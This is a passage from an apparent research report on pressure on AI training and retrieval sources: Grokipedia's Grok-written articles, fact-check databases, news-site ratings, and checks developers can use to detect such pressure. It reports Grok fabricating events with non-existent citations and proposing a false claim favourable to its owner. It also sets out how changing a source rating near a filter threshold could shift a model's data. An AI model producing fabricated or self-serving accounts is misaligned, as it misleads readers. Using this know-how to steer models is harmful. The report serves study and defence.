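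Musk also had a personal quarrel with Wikipedia. Harrison writes in *Nine Based Takes on Grokipedia* that Musk was once a fan but got angry because the first sentence of his entry included the word "investor". His Grokipedia entry quotes a former SpaceX employee who calls him "the best mentor I ever had".

### How Grok writes and corrects articles

In September 2025, Musk said that Grok assesses what is true, partly true, false or missing in a page, such as a Wikipedia article, then rewrites the page to remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths and add context (Fortune, 2025). On a podcast that October, he said he had asked for Wikipedia's million most popular articles to be rewritten this way, according to EDMO, a European disinformation observatory.

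Readers cannot edit articles directly, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, which found that Grok had also come to write more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

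Some of the rejections look like sensible editing. Grok turned down its own proposal to add a spat between the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a Fox News host, calling it a minor conflict. But on January 31, 2026, Grok proposed adding to Musk's article that the Epstein files had never mentioned him. Files about Jeffrey Epstein released the day before had mentioned Musk several times. CJR also cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had previously manipulated Grok's answers case by case. It is unclear how much he can affect the encyclopedia in the same way.

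Grok's fabrications are especially hard to correct. The journalist Charlie Savage tried to help someone remove fictional events from Grokipedia, for which Grok had cited articles that don't exist. Grok rejected the correction at first because it lacked good evidence. Savage (2026) points out in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that no authoritative source says an imaginary event never happened. He suggested trying again with a Justice Department press release, which would at least give Grok a real date to compare with its story. On Wikipedia, an editor can delete a claim that has no source, and anyone who wants to restore it has to find one.

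### Five months without updates

Grokipedia's updates stopped in spring 2026. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit and found no decisions made in the previous three months. On ChatGPT's page, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on April 24 and none since. Readers had asked for the SpaceX article to mention the company's June 12 stock market launch, but by August it still didn't.

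Archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24 were compared to check whether Grok was still changing articles without showing it. The body text was the same in every pair. Spam doesn't explain the halt in updates, because 97% of all suggestions were factual updates and Grok had been accepting about three-quarters of those. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* reports that xAI did not respond to questions about the halt.

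DiResta and Robertson also found that the public log of past decisions was unreliable. An apparent mass rewrite on March 14 broke the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the site then relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of the ten edits Grok approved in launch week now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

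Grokipedia has since resumed updates. On September 30, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was rechecking some articles and processing readers' suggestions. Adair confirmed in November that updates had resumed, but said the articles were often out of date. The article about him had 32 errors in 5,600 words, and a second article merged his career with a baseball player's of the same name.

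### What Grok kept and what it changed

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) made the first large comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia. They downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia within three days of its launch and matched it with a copy of English Wikipedia from the same week. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, though this study was not part of that work.

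They cut the articles into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens and measured how similar the chunks were by comparing their embeddings, which here represent whole passages instead of single words. About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that their content came from Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals. The rest averaged 0.77, but some were also copies. One article without a notice, about an Indian power station, reproduced Wikipedia's typo "Commissioned on 1996".

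Grok had rewritten politics, history, society and biography much more than science or sport. On subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% of the articles had no Wikipedia notice. The method measures how much the meaning changed and can miss a slanted adjective, so it says little about bias. The two encyclopedias' sources are easier to compare:

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
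| Citations to sources that Wikipedia editors rate generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they rate generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites scoring 0.6 or more out of 1 on outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows are based on the list that Musk objects to. The last row instead uses scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites, and it shows the same pattern. Most citations on both sites go to sources that neither the list nor the ratings cover. Citations to the worst sources are rare but hard to defend, whatever one's view of the media. Grokipedia cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, and Wikipedia never did.

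PolitiFact sampled passages where Grokipedia departs from Wikipedia and found that the new material often lacked support or was misleading or opinionated. Larry Sanger, whose criticisms of Wikipedia Musk largely shares, reviewed the first version in an article titled *Grokipedia*. He called it readable but found that several errors came from Grok relying on bad sources that a person might have questioned.

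### Biographies of politicians

In November 2026, Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared American politicians' biographies on the two sites. They used a classifier for political text to estimate the probability that the author of each sentence supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. They then calculated two numbers for each politician:

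lean = average probability of supporting conservatives − average probability of supporting liberals

lean shift = lean on Grokipedia − lean on Wikipedia

For example, both sites report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in 2019. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. Over the whole biography, DeWine's lean was 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia.

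That is also the average shift for the 572 Republicans in the February 2026 sample, 89% of whom moved to the right. Among the 590 Democrats, 53% moved right and the average shift was 0.001. The Democratic biographies had changed too, but Grok had added about as much liberal-sounding text as conservative-sounding text, so the two cancelled out. The results were nearly the same in November, after the March rewrite.

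Koch and Posztos then compared lean with voting record for 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, using a standard score that runs from roughly −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each extra point on that scale went with an increase in lean of 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as much. They conclude that Grokipedia makes politicians sound further apart politically but does not favour a party. Conservatives sound more conservative than on Wikipedia, and the most liberal politicians sound more liberal, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

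Their own equation makes the result less even-handed than this suggests:

lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A politician with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while one with a score of −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. Anyone with a score above about −0.3, including moderate Democrats, moves right. The stretching thus comes with a general move to the right, but these figures don't prove favouritism, because zero on the voting scale is not a natural definition of the political centre.

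There is better evidence that Grokipedia does not specially help Musk's allies. Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where his political group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races where it had spent nothing. The first group's biographies shifted by 0.172 and the second group's by 0.156. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out modest favouritism.

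The classifier's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's positions. A biography that says more about a senator's votes against abortion may score as more conservative even if it doesn't praise those votes. Grokipedia's articles are usually longer, so the extra description could produce much of the stretching. The ratio stayed close to two in the third of pairs with the most similar lengths, which is some evidence against that explanation, but an article of the same length can still give more of its space to ideology. People would have to read a sample of the sentences to check whether they take a side or only describe positions.

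*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), an earlier audit, measured whether articles favour their subjects. It used four models, including Grok, to rate articles about 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

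The audit found a clearer political preference than Koch and Posztos did. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. Wikipedia treated the second group somewhat better than average. If Grok wrote about everyone as a supporter would, politicians at both ends of the spectrum should benefit. The two studies cover different countries and questions, so both could be right. The audit's own weakness is that nobody compared the models' ratings with human ones, and all four models agreed exactly on only about a quarter of the articles.

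### Citations in other companies' chatbots

The web analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, or about 80 million a year at that rate. The site's own counter shows more than 83 million views for the article on Barack Obama alone. Much of that count is probably automated.

Chatbots also pass Grokipedia's content to people who may never visit the site. In January 2026 The Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, more than a dozen questions, and its answers cited Grokipedia nine times. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reports that the questions included the pay of Iran's Basij militia, the ownership of an Iranian foundation, and the life of the historian Richard Evans. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia when asked about media bias against Donald Trump. There may be little reliable information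 online about the Iranian topics. A dozen or so questions chosen by journalists can't establish how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia. Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content has also appeared in Claude's answers.

OpenAI replied that the model searches a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and filters out links associated with severe harms, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. That filter would presumably block a page with instructions for a weapon but not one that misstates who owns a foundation.

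The largest count comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. DiResta and Robertson report that by March 2026 it had found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. The count doesn't show how many of the cited passages were wrong, or whether the chatbots would have answered differently without them. But because chatbots cite Grokipedia, the halt in April could affect people who had never visited the site. A chatbot that relied on Grokipedia in July would have found nothing about SpaceX's stock market launch.

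### From model to encyclopedia to model

All of these citations are evidence of retrieval. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, less than two months after Grokipedia, so its pretraining is very unlikely to have included much of the site. Olmo 3's web text ends in 2024, so it cannot include any. Later models may well have trained on Grokipedia, since its pages are on the open web and Triedman and Mantzarlis publicly released their nearly complete copy. Vlahos and colleagues mention training only as a possibility, and there is no public evidence yet that any developer has trained a model on Grokipedia.

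In June 2025, four months before Grokipedia launched, Elon Musk posted on X that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. Built In's *Elon Musk Just Released His Own ‘Anti-Woke’ Wikipedia* suggests that he wants to do this because Grok learns from news outlets and academic studies that often disagree with him. Rewriting those sources would change what the next Grok learns in training, so xAI would not have to correct its answers afterwards.

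A small version of this loop already exists inside Grokipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that X users had shared. One supports a sentence near the top of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. That conversation began when a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok's reply ended with a warning that some of the dirt was speculative. Grokipedia repeated a claim from the reply without the warning. If a crawler collects the article, a later model could learn the claim as encyclopedia text, with no sign that it came from a request for dirt.

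Training on text that a model has rewritten is not unusual. Soofi S's developers deliberately used tens of thousands of Wikipedia articles rewritten this way. But they knew which text was synthetic and chose how much of it to use, whereas a developer that picks up Grokipedia in a general web crawl may not know that the text is synthetic or how much of it is in the training data.

How far the loop could shift a later model depends on what else that model reads. As a rough illustration, suppose a model's slant simply follows the average of the text about a politician, and that everything except Grokipedia leans the way Wikipedia does. If Grokipedia supplied a tenth of the text, the slope that Koch and Posztos measured would rise from 0.210 to:

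0.9 × 0.210 + 0.1 × 0.437 ≈ 0.233

That is an increase of about 11%. Grokipedia's share would probably be far below a tenth for a famous senator, but it might be half for a deputy minister in a small country.

Grokipedia's mistakes can help show whether a model was trained on it. For example, Grokipedia wrongly stated that Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, hit 20 home runs for the Montgomery Rebels. Probably no other source made this claim before Adair wrote about the error in November 2026. If a model trained only on earlier data describes him as a former minor league baseball player without using web search, it very likely learned that from Grokipedia.

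## Fact-check databases and source ratings under pressure

The comparison of Grokipedia's sources with Wikipedia's depended on ratings that people had already given to thousands of news sites. AI developers can also use such ratings, along with databases of fact checks, to decide which text a model learns from or retrieves. Most fact-checking organisations are small and short of money, and since 2025 they and the rating companies have faced US government action and lost support from technology companies. Anyone who changes a verdict, or puts the organisation behind it out of business, could in principle change a model without editing any article.

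### One fact check and one rating

ClaimReview is the common format for fact checks. Fact-checkers add its tags to their articles so that software can find the claim and the verdict. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) describes it as probably the largest structured data project in journalism. If a fact-checker investigated the restaurant chain's eggs, the record might look like this invented one:

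| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim reviewed | "All our eggs come from cage-free hens" |
| Who made the claim, and when | The restaurant chain, March 2026 |
| Rating | 1 out of 5, "False" |
| Reviewer | The fact-checking organisation |
| Address | A link to the full article |

The evidence stays in the article, so software that reads only the record gets a verdict without the reasons for it.

A site rating applies to every article an outlet publishes, including the accurate ones. NewsGuard, the company that audited chatbots for Pravda network claims, has journalists score news sites out of 100 and explain each score. A site with at least 60 points meets basic standards of credibility and transparency, according to *News consumption and social media regulations policy* (2021). NewsGuard has consistently rated The Daily Wire, a conservative American site, as unreliable. The Daily Wire's *Microsoft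 Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* reports that NewsGuard once wrote that the site "distorts facts to advance a partisan agenda".

### Four routes into a model

Nearly all fact checks are free web pages, so models can train on them. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of these, 3.6% put any fact checks behind a paywall. While 62.8% did not block AI crawlers, 14.6% did, and the rest were unsure. Much of this text has probably reached training sets through Common Crawl. Formal agreements with AI companies were rare, at 2.9% of the organisations, and the survey does not identify the companies or how they use the material.

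Verdicts and ratings can also serve as the answer key when testing models. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) tested models on 23,495 claims that PolitiFact had rated. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) had models judge the home pages of 2,302 news sites that NewsGuard had labelled reliable or unreliable. A model does well on such a test by agreeing with the rater, so a developer that trained a model to improve its score would also be teaching it the rater's opinions. Both studies are academic. Developers may run similar tests, but there is little public evidence that they do.

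Developers could also use ratings to filter training data. They already remove much of the web text they collect, and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) measured the effects of dropping whole types of source and of filtering out toxic or low-quality pages. No developer appears to have disclosed a filter based on NewsGuard's scores or similar ones. The closest documented case is TildeOpen, whose developers excluded the Pravda network by name.

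The best-documented use is in retrieval, by Microsoft's search engine Bing. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Microsoft (2026) says that Bing uses "trustworthiness indicators" from fact-checkers and research organisations to help set a site's authority score, which affects its rank. The same system applies to Bing's AI features. In the previous year's report, Microsoft (2025) says that Bing has read ClaimReview tags since 2017 and that filters keep content Bing considers "low authority" out of AI answers.

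Microsoft does not disclose how much weight the indicators carry or name all the raters that supply them. Reporters Without Borders may be one, since Microsoft's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2024) report describes a partnership to use that group's data on news outlets. A change in a rating could affect what Bing's AI features retrieve, but nobody outside the company can calculate by how much.

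### What four points can remove

Suppose a developer drops every news site that scores below 60. Its collection contains 1,000 articles about an immigration bill, of which 600 oppose the bill and 400 support it. One large site with a score of 62 published 250 of the supportive articles. If the site's score falls to 58, all 250 disappear:

share of supportive articles before = 400 / 1,000 = 40%

share of supportive articles after = 150 / 750 = 20%

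The site might have lost those points for something unrelated to the bill, such as not disclosing who owns it. The filter would also remove its sports and court coverage, except for copies on other sites.

Such a small change has a large effect because the threshold is fixed. A site that fell from 95 to 91 would lose nothing, so anyone hoping to influence a model this way would gain most by challenging ratings close to the threshold. If the developer instead weighted each article by its site's score, a fall from 62 to 58 would reduce the site's weight by only about 6%. Bing combines several signals, so a small change in one rating probably has a more gradual effect there.

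### The Federal Trade Commission and NewsGuard

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts of conservative media, possibly in violation of antitrust law. On May 20, 2025 the FTC ordered the company to provide records about its ratings, methods and communications, and to identify employees and rated outlets back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

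The FTC also set a condition on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) links the FTC's campaign to the conservative broadcaster's unhappiness with its NewsGuard rating.

NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. FIRE (2026), which represents NewsGuard, argues that rating news is journalism protected by the First Amendment. The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation, and in March it refused to cancel the demand. It dropped the demand in April after settling with three more advertising groups (Dentsu, WPP and Publicis). The settlements bar these groups from directing advertisers' money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" unless an advertiser explicitly asks.

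A federal judge then declined to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in autumn 2026 appeals court judges questioned its lawyer about that harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Regulators can reasonably investigate whether competing advertising agencies agreed to boycott a publisher. The settlements go further because they also restrict an agency that decides on its own to consider accuracy. They apply to advertising, not AI, and no rating is known to have changed because of them. But NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers, and if the settlements reduce that income, it might rate fewer sites or update its ratings less often.

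Microsoft's dealings with NewsGuard are more closely connected to AI. Windows Central's *NewsGuard now free on Microsoft Edge as part of expanded partnership* reported that an earlier agreement gave Bing NewsGuard's data in real time and let every Microsoft department use the ratings. In December 2024 Senator Cruz, who later wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, asked Microsoft why it was funding NewsGuard's teaching materials. According to The Daily Wire, Microsoft replied that the relationship was limited to one donation. But in September 2025 Microsoft's website still described NewsGuard's ratings as part of Search Coach, a search tool for students. After conservative groups complained that autumn, Microsoft removed the references and told The Daily Wire that it "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard".

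Microsoft gave no reason, and The Daily Wire has a stake in the story. It is also unclear whether Bing was still using NewsGuard's scores when the contract ended. If it was, its AI features lost one of their signals after political pressure on Microsoft, even though no rating had changed.

### Whether the raters are partisan

Critics say NewsGuard rates conservative sites harshly and overlooks the faults of established outlets. The Daily Wire complains that Politico has never corrected an article about former intelligence officers' discredited claims that Hunter Biden's laptop was Russian disinformation. The Daily Wire also objects that NewsGuard has received money from the US Defense and State Departments. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings.

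The Politico example raises a fair question about how NewsGuard treats corrections, but one article cannot establish a pattern. Complaints from both sides don't prove fairness either, because a rater could annoy both and still be harder on one. The main question, as with Wikipedia's source ratings, is whether equally accurate outlets get equal scores. Testing that would require people to check articles without knowing who published them, then compare each outlet's errors with its rating.

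Researchers have more often compared raters with one another. *NELA-GT-2018* (2019) combined eight organisations' labels for news outlets, including those from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) combined several raters' labels for 5,332 sites and compared its reliability estimates with NewsGuard's scores. Agreement between raters would suggest that NewsGuard's judgements are not unusual, but the raters could all share the same bias. Media Bias/Fact Check's list of questionable sites ranges from the extreme left to the extreme right, so it does not penalise only one side, though it could still be biased.

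### Fewer fact-checkers and less money

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop paying independent organisations to check posts in the United States, the only country where it has formally ended the programme. In 2025, 56.2% of the organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed still took part in the programme, down from 61.4% the year before. The table shows the average share of revenue they reported from three sources.

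| Source of revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Meta's fact-checking programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| TikTok's fact-checking programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |

These averages are probably too high, because the survey's 2025 figures for all eleven income sources add up to about 128%. Each average perhaps leaves out organisations that entered nothing for that source. The fall in Meta's share is still large. In the survey, 56.9% of organisations got at least half their income from a single source, and only 22.6% called their finances sustainable.

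Most fact-checkers have survived so far. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but up from about 180 at the end of 2016. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 stopped, and the number in the United States fell from 65 to 61. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after its longtime author left in July 2025.

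Counting projects probably understates the loss of fact-checking text, because a project can survive while covering less. The share of surveyed organisations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% in 2024 to 55.5% in 2025, and the share that checked historical claims fell from 59.9% to 40.1%. When nobody fact-checks a false claim, a chatbot that searches for it is more likely to find little reliable information about it (a data void).

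Google's decision affects how easily software can find the fact checks that remain. On June 12, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out several search result displays, including the ClaimReview display for fact checks, because people did not commonly use them. Google said the change would not affect how pages rank, but Full Fact objected that it would make reliable information harder to find. Google had earlier told the EU that people there saw its fact-check displays 120 million times in the first half of 2024, according to an article reposted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. That is about 660,000 views a day, which is a large number but could still be a small fraction of all searches.

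ClaimReview tags are on the fact-checkers' own pages, so no records disappeared, and Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 still lists ClaimReview among Bing's sources. But fact-checkers now have less reason to add the tags. If many stop, Bing and any developer that relies on the format will find fewer verdicts, even if the articles are still online.

### Visa restrictions

The US government has also used visa policy to put pressure on foreign fact-checkers. In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered complicit in censoring Americans. In a memo dated December 2, the department told staff to reject applicants who had worked in fact-checking or content moderation, with a focus on visas for highly skilled workers, according to WYSU's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025). The International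 Fact-Checking Network replied that fact-checkers publish evidence for everyone to see, which "strengthens public debate — it does not censor it", in a statement carried by VERA Files' *IFCN statement on U.S. visa restrictions targeting fact-checkers* (2025).

*Trump visa policy chills free speech* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the State Department has said it sanctioned five people under the policy, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton. On July 14, 2026, federal judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while a lawsuit by researchers continues, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*. The restrictions could discourage people from joining the profession or putting their names on their work, but any effect on the databases would be slow and hard to separate from the effect of the funding shortage.

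### Whether any model has changed

Nobody appears to have measured a model before and after a fact-check database shrank or a site's rating changed. The closest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), which used PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. Models judged political claims well when the researchers supplied a curated database of fact checks, but were unreliable without one, even when they could reason at length and search the web.

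This suggests that a system built on such a database would get worse if the database lost much of its content. However, the researchers used PolitiFact's verdicts both to help the models and to mark their answers, so some of the improvement is just agreement with PolitiFact. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, which may find the same facts in news reports. Researchers could test the effect more directly by removing one year of fact checks from the database and seeing which answers changed. To test the effect of ratings, they would have to compare Bing's AI answers from before and after Microsoft's contract with NewsGuard ended, which is possible only if somebody saved the earlier answers.

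## How developers can detect pressure on their sources

Outside researchers have rarely been able to compare models trained before and after a change in their sources. Developers can, because they hold the training data and can keep old snapshots, models and answers. The table lists seven checks, starting with the source and ending with the model's answers.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
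|---|---|---|---|
| Compare snapshots | Text that editors added, removed or reworded | Slant already present in the older snapshot | People to read the changes |
| Look for coordinated editing | Accounts that behave alike | Lone editors; whether the coordination does harm | Specialist software and careful review |
| Log rules, owners and opt-outs | Decisions that affect many pages at once | Private threats and self-censorship | Regular staff time |
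| Audit the corpus by topic | A source that dominates one subject | Text that nobody published | A pass over the data, or a large sample |
| Run memorisation probes | Passages the model trained on | Text it learned from but can't recite | A few thousand prompts |
| Ask in several languages | Valence that differs by language | Slant that all the languages share | Translation and judging |
| Train on old and new snapshots | The effect of the changed text | Pressure that affected both snapshots | Extra training runs |

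### Comparing snapshots

Developers can compare two copies of an encyclopedia mostly by matching sentences. To study Ruwiki, Trokhymovych and colleagues used software to list the sentences that Ruwiki's editors had added to or deleted from their copies of Russian Wikipedia's articles. The software counted an added sentence as a rewording of a deleted one if the two were more than 60% similar, based on how many characters differed.

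The same method works on two snapshots of one encyclopedia. *When to Review* (2026), a study of how to keep models up to date, compared English Wikipedia snapshots from November 2023 and January 2024 and extracted the new and reworded sentences.

Most of the differences will be routine, so a developer has to choose which ones to read. Disputed pages are a good place to start, because the articles that Ruwiki's editors changed had almost twice the revert rate on Russian Wikipedia as the ones they left alone. *Contested Citations* (2025) lists frequent edits, reverts and deleted words as common measures of conflict. It also cites an estimate that nearly 99% of English Wikipedia articles develop smoothly, which would still leave about 70,000 that don't. Language models could help sort the edits, and *WikiSTAR* (2026) provides human-labelled examples for testing how well they classify changes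 to scientific articles.

A filter for disputes would probably miss the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, because other editors left their additions in place. A developer should also read a random sample of changes to pages with little dispute.

Developers also have to compare the same pages in both snapshots. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), a study of Grokipedia later extended to September 2026, found that 69 articles had changed little in length or number of citations over ten months. None of the 69 cited Grokipedia itself in November 2025, while 29 of 1,000 articles in a larger sample did in September 2026. The practice may not be new, because even if the rate had always been 29 in 1,000, a random sample of 69 articles would contain no such citation about 13% of the time.

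### Looking for coordinated editing

Much of the published work on detection concerns sockpuppets, the multiple accounts that one person runs. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, trained a classifier on thousands of past investigations. In each new case, it learned from one account's edit summaries, the short notes that editors attach to their changes, and then tried to identify edits by the same person's other accounts. About 69% of the edits it flagged were sockpuppet edits, and it found about 71% of all sockpuppet edits.

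Those figures would be much worse on Wikipedia as a whole. About a third of the edits in the dataset came from sockpuppets, and the results imply that the classifier wrongly flagged roughly one genuine edit in six. If 1% of edits came from sockpuppets, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The classifier also does poorly when editors leave the edit summary blank. Raszewski and De Kock say it cannot replace human investigators and warn that it could expose people who use a second account for their own safety.

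Detecting groups of different people requires other methods, which look for accounts that behave alike or act at nearly the same time. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports good results in finding coordination but only limited results in separating harmful coordination from harmless. Activists, for example, may coordinate openly and honestly. Deception also doesn't require coordination, since one person can deceive people with a single fake account.

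The timing of edits is another clue. In August 2023, 53% of Ruwiki's edits fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% of Russian Wikipedia's. This suggests that Ruwiki relied more on paid staff. On Wikipedia, edits by thousands of volunteers would hide such a pattern unless a developer examined a small group of accounts separately. Even then, the accounts might belong to retired volunteers, who also edit on weekday mornings.

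### Logging rules, owners and opt-outs

Some changes affect thousands of pages before any one page looks unusual. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the median time a source stayed in an article fell to about a third of what it was after Wikipedia's editors judged the source unreliable. ("NPOV" is Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.) A developer that logs each new rating with its date can predict which articles will lose citations and won't mistake the removals for thousands of unrelated edits.

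The log should also record who holds a project's senior positions, who owns each news outlet and which outlets block which crawlers. Such a record would have shown a few friends taking the senior positions at Croatian Wikipedia long before anyone compared the articles. The log should include labels assigned by other organisations too, because State Media Monitor can change the status of millions of pages with a single reclassification.

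Developers with their own crawlers can collect much of the information on opt-outs automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company's crawler follows robots.txt, so it already has to read each site's instructions. Saving dated copies of those instructions would show whether independent outlets were opting out faster than state-controlled ones.

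### Auditing the corpus by topic

Suppose a training set has 10 million documents, and 20,000 of them (0.2%) come from one news agency. If 25,000 documents mention a border dispute and 5,000 of those come from the agency, it supplies 20% of the documents on the dispute. An audit that measures only the agency's share of the whole corpus would miss this concentration. Waight and colleagues found a similar concentration of Chinese government wording on pages that mention political leaders.

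The developer has to decide what counts as a topic. Keywords are easy to use but incomplete. One study that Johnson and colleagues cite measured slant with a list of partisan terms, and 60% of English Wikipedia's articles on US politics contained none of them.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* describes a more thorough method, in which researchers extracted individual facts from articles by Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets and used software to group similar facts into topics. In English, more than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics contained only facts from Russian outlets. On most of the ten topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the facts. In the two countries' own languages, 236 of 247 topics included facts from both sides.

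That comparison leaves out every other source. The BBC or Wikipedia may cover many of those 1,100 topics well, so a developer would have to count all the text on each topic before concluding that one state dominated it. Sorting the sources by an outside rating would leave most of them unsorted. Johnson and colleagues report that researchers who tried this with 29 million citations from English Wikipedia could match only 16.6% to a political-leaning score.

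### Testing the model

Memorisation probes are less useful to developers than to outsiders, because a developer can search its own training data. The probes can still reveal text that entered that data indirectly. For example, the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 includes synthetic data from other models, which could repeat passages those models had memorised.

Unlike probes, asking the same question in several languages tests a model's answers. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) did this with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 political topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten with neutral instructions. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the model's passages for the position from those against it, then placed the neutrally prompted passages on a scale between the two.

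The researchers separated consistent differences from the variation between individual passages. Language accounted for 62% of the consistent differences, mostly because its effect depended on the topic, while the choice of model accounted for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer has to test each topic in each language.

Consistent differences made up only 12% of the variation, however. The other 88% was among passages on the same topic, in the same language and from the same model, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Developers can therefore learn very little from asking a single question in two languages.

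The average of ten models also predicted the eleventh model's pattern fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61. Shared training sources could explain this, but so could the translated prompts, which were the same for every model. Amayuelas and colleagues had no access to the training data and could not trace the differences to a source. Models differ by language anyway, so a gap alone is weak evidence of pressure, though a gap that widens after a source changes is better evidence.

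The most direct check is to train several copies of a small model on the older snapshot of the source and several on the newer one, keeping all other data the same, and compare their answers. A developer needs several copies for each snapshot because the order of the training documents alone can change the answers. Comparing last year's commercial model with this year's would not work, because nearly everything else about them will have changed too.

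Developers can use less compute by continuing to train an existing model on only the new and reworded sentences, as *When to Review* did. Like other continued pretraining on text that isn't mixed with other data, this exaggerates the effect. It also misses deletions. If editors remove a paragraph about a massacre, the removal leaves no new sentence to train on.

Systems that retrieve pages need a separate test in which some of the pages are missing or contradictory. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how well models answer questions about the positions of German and Dutch parties. With good information, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. When the information was absent, the Chinese model Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others. A developer that tested only with complete information would have missed this gap.

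### How many prompts a test needs

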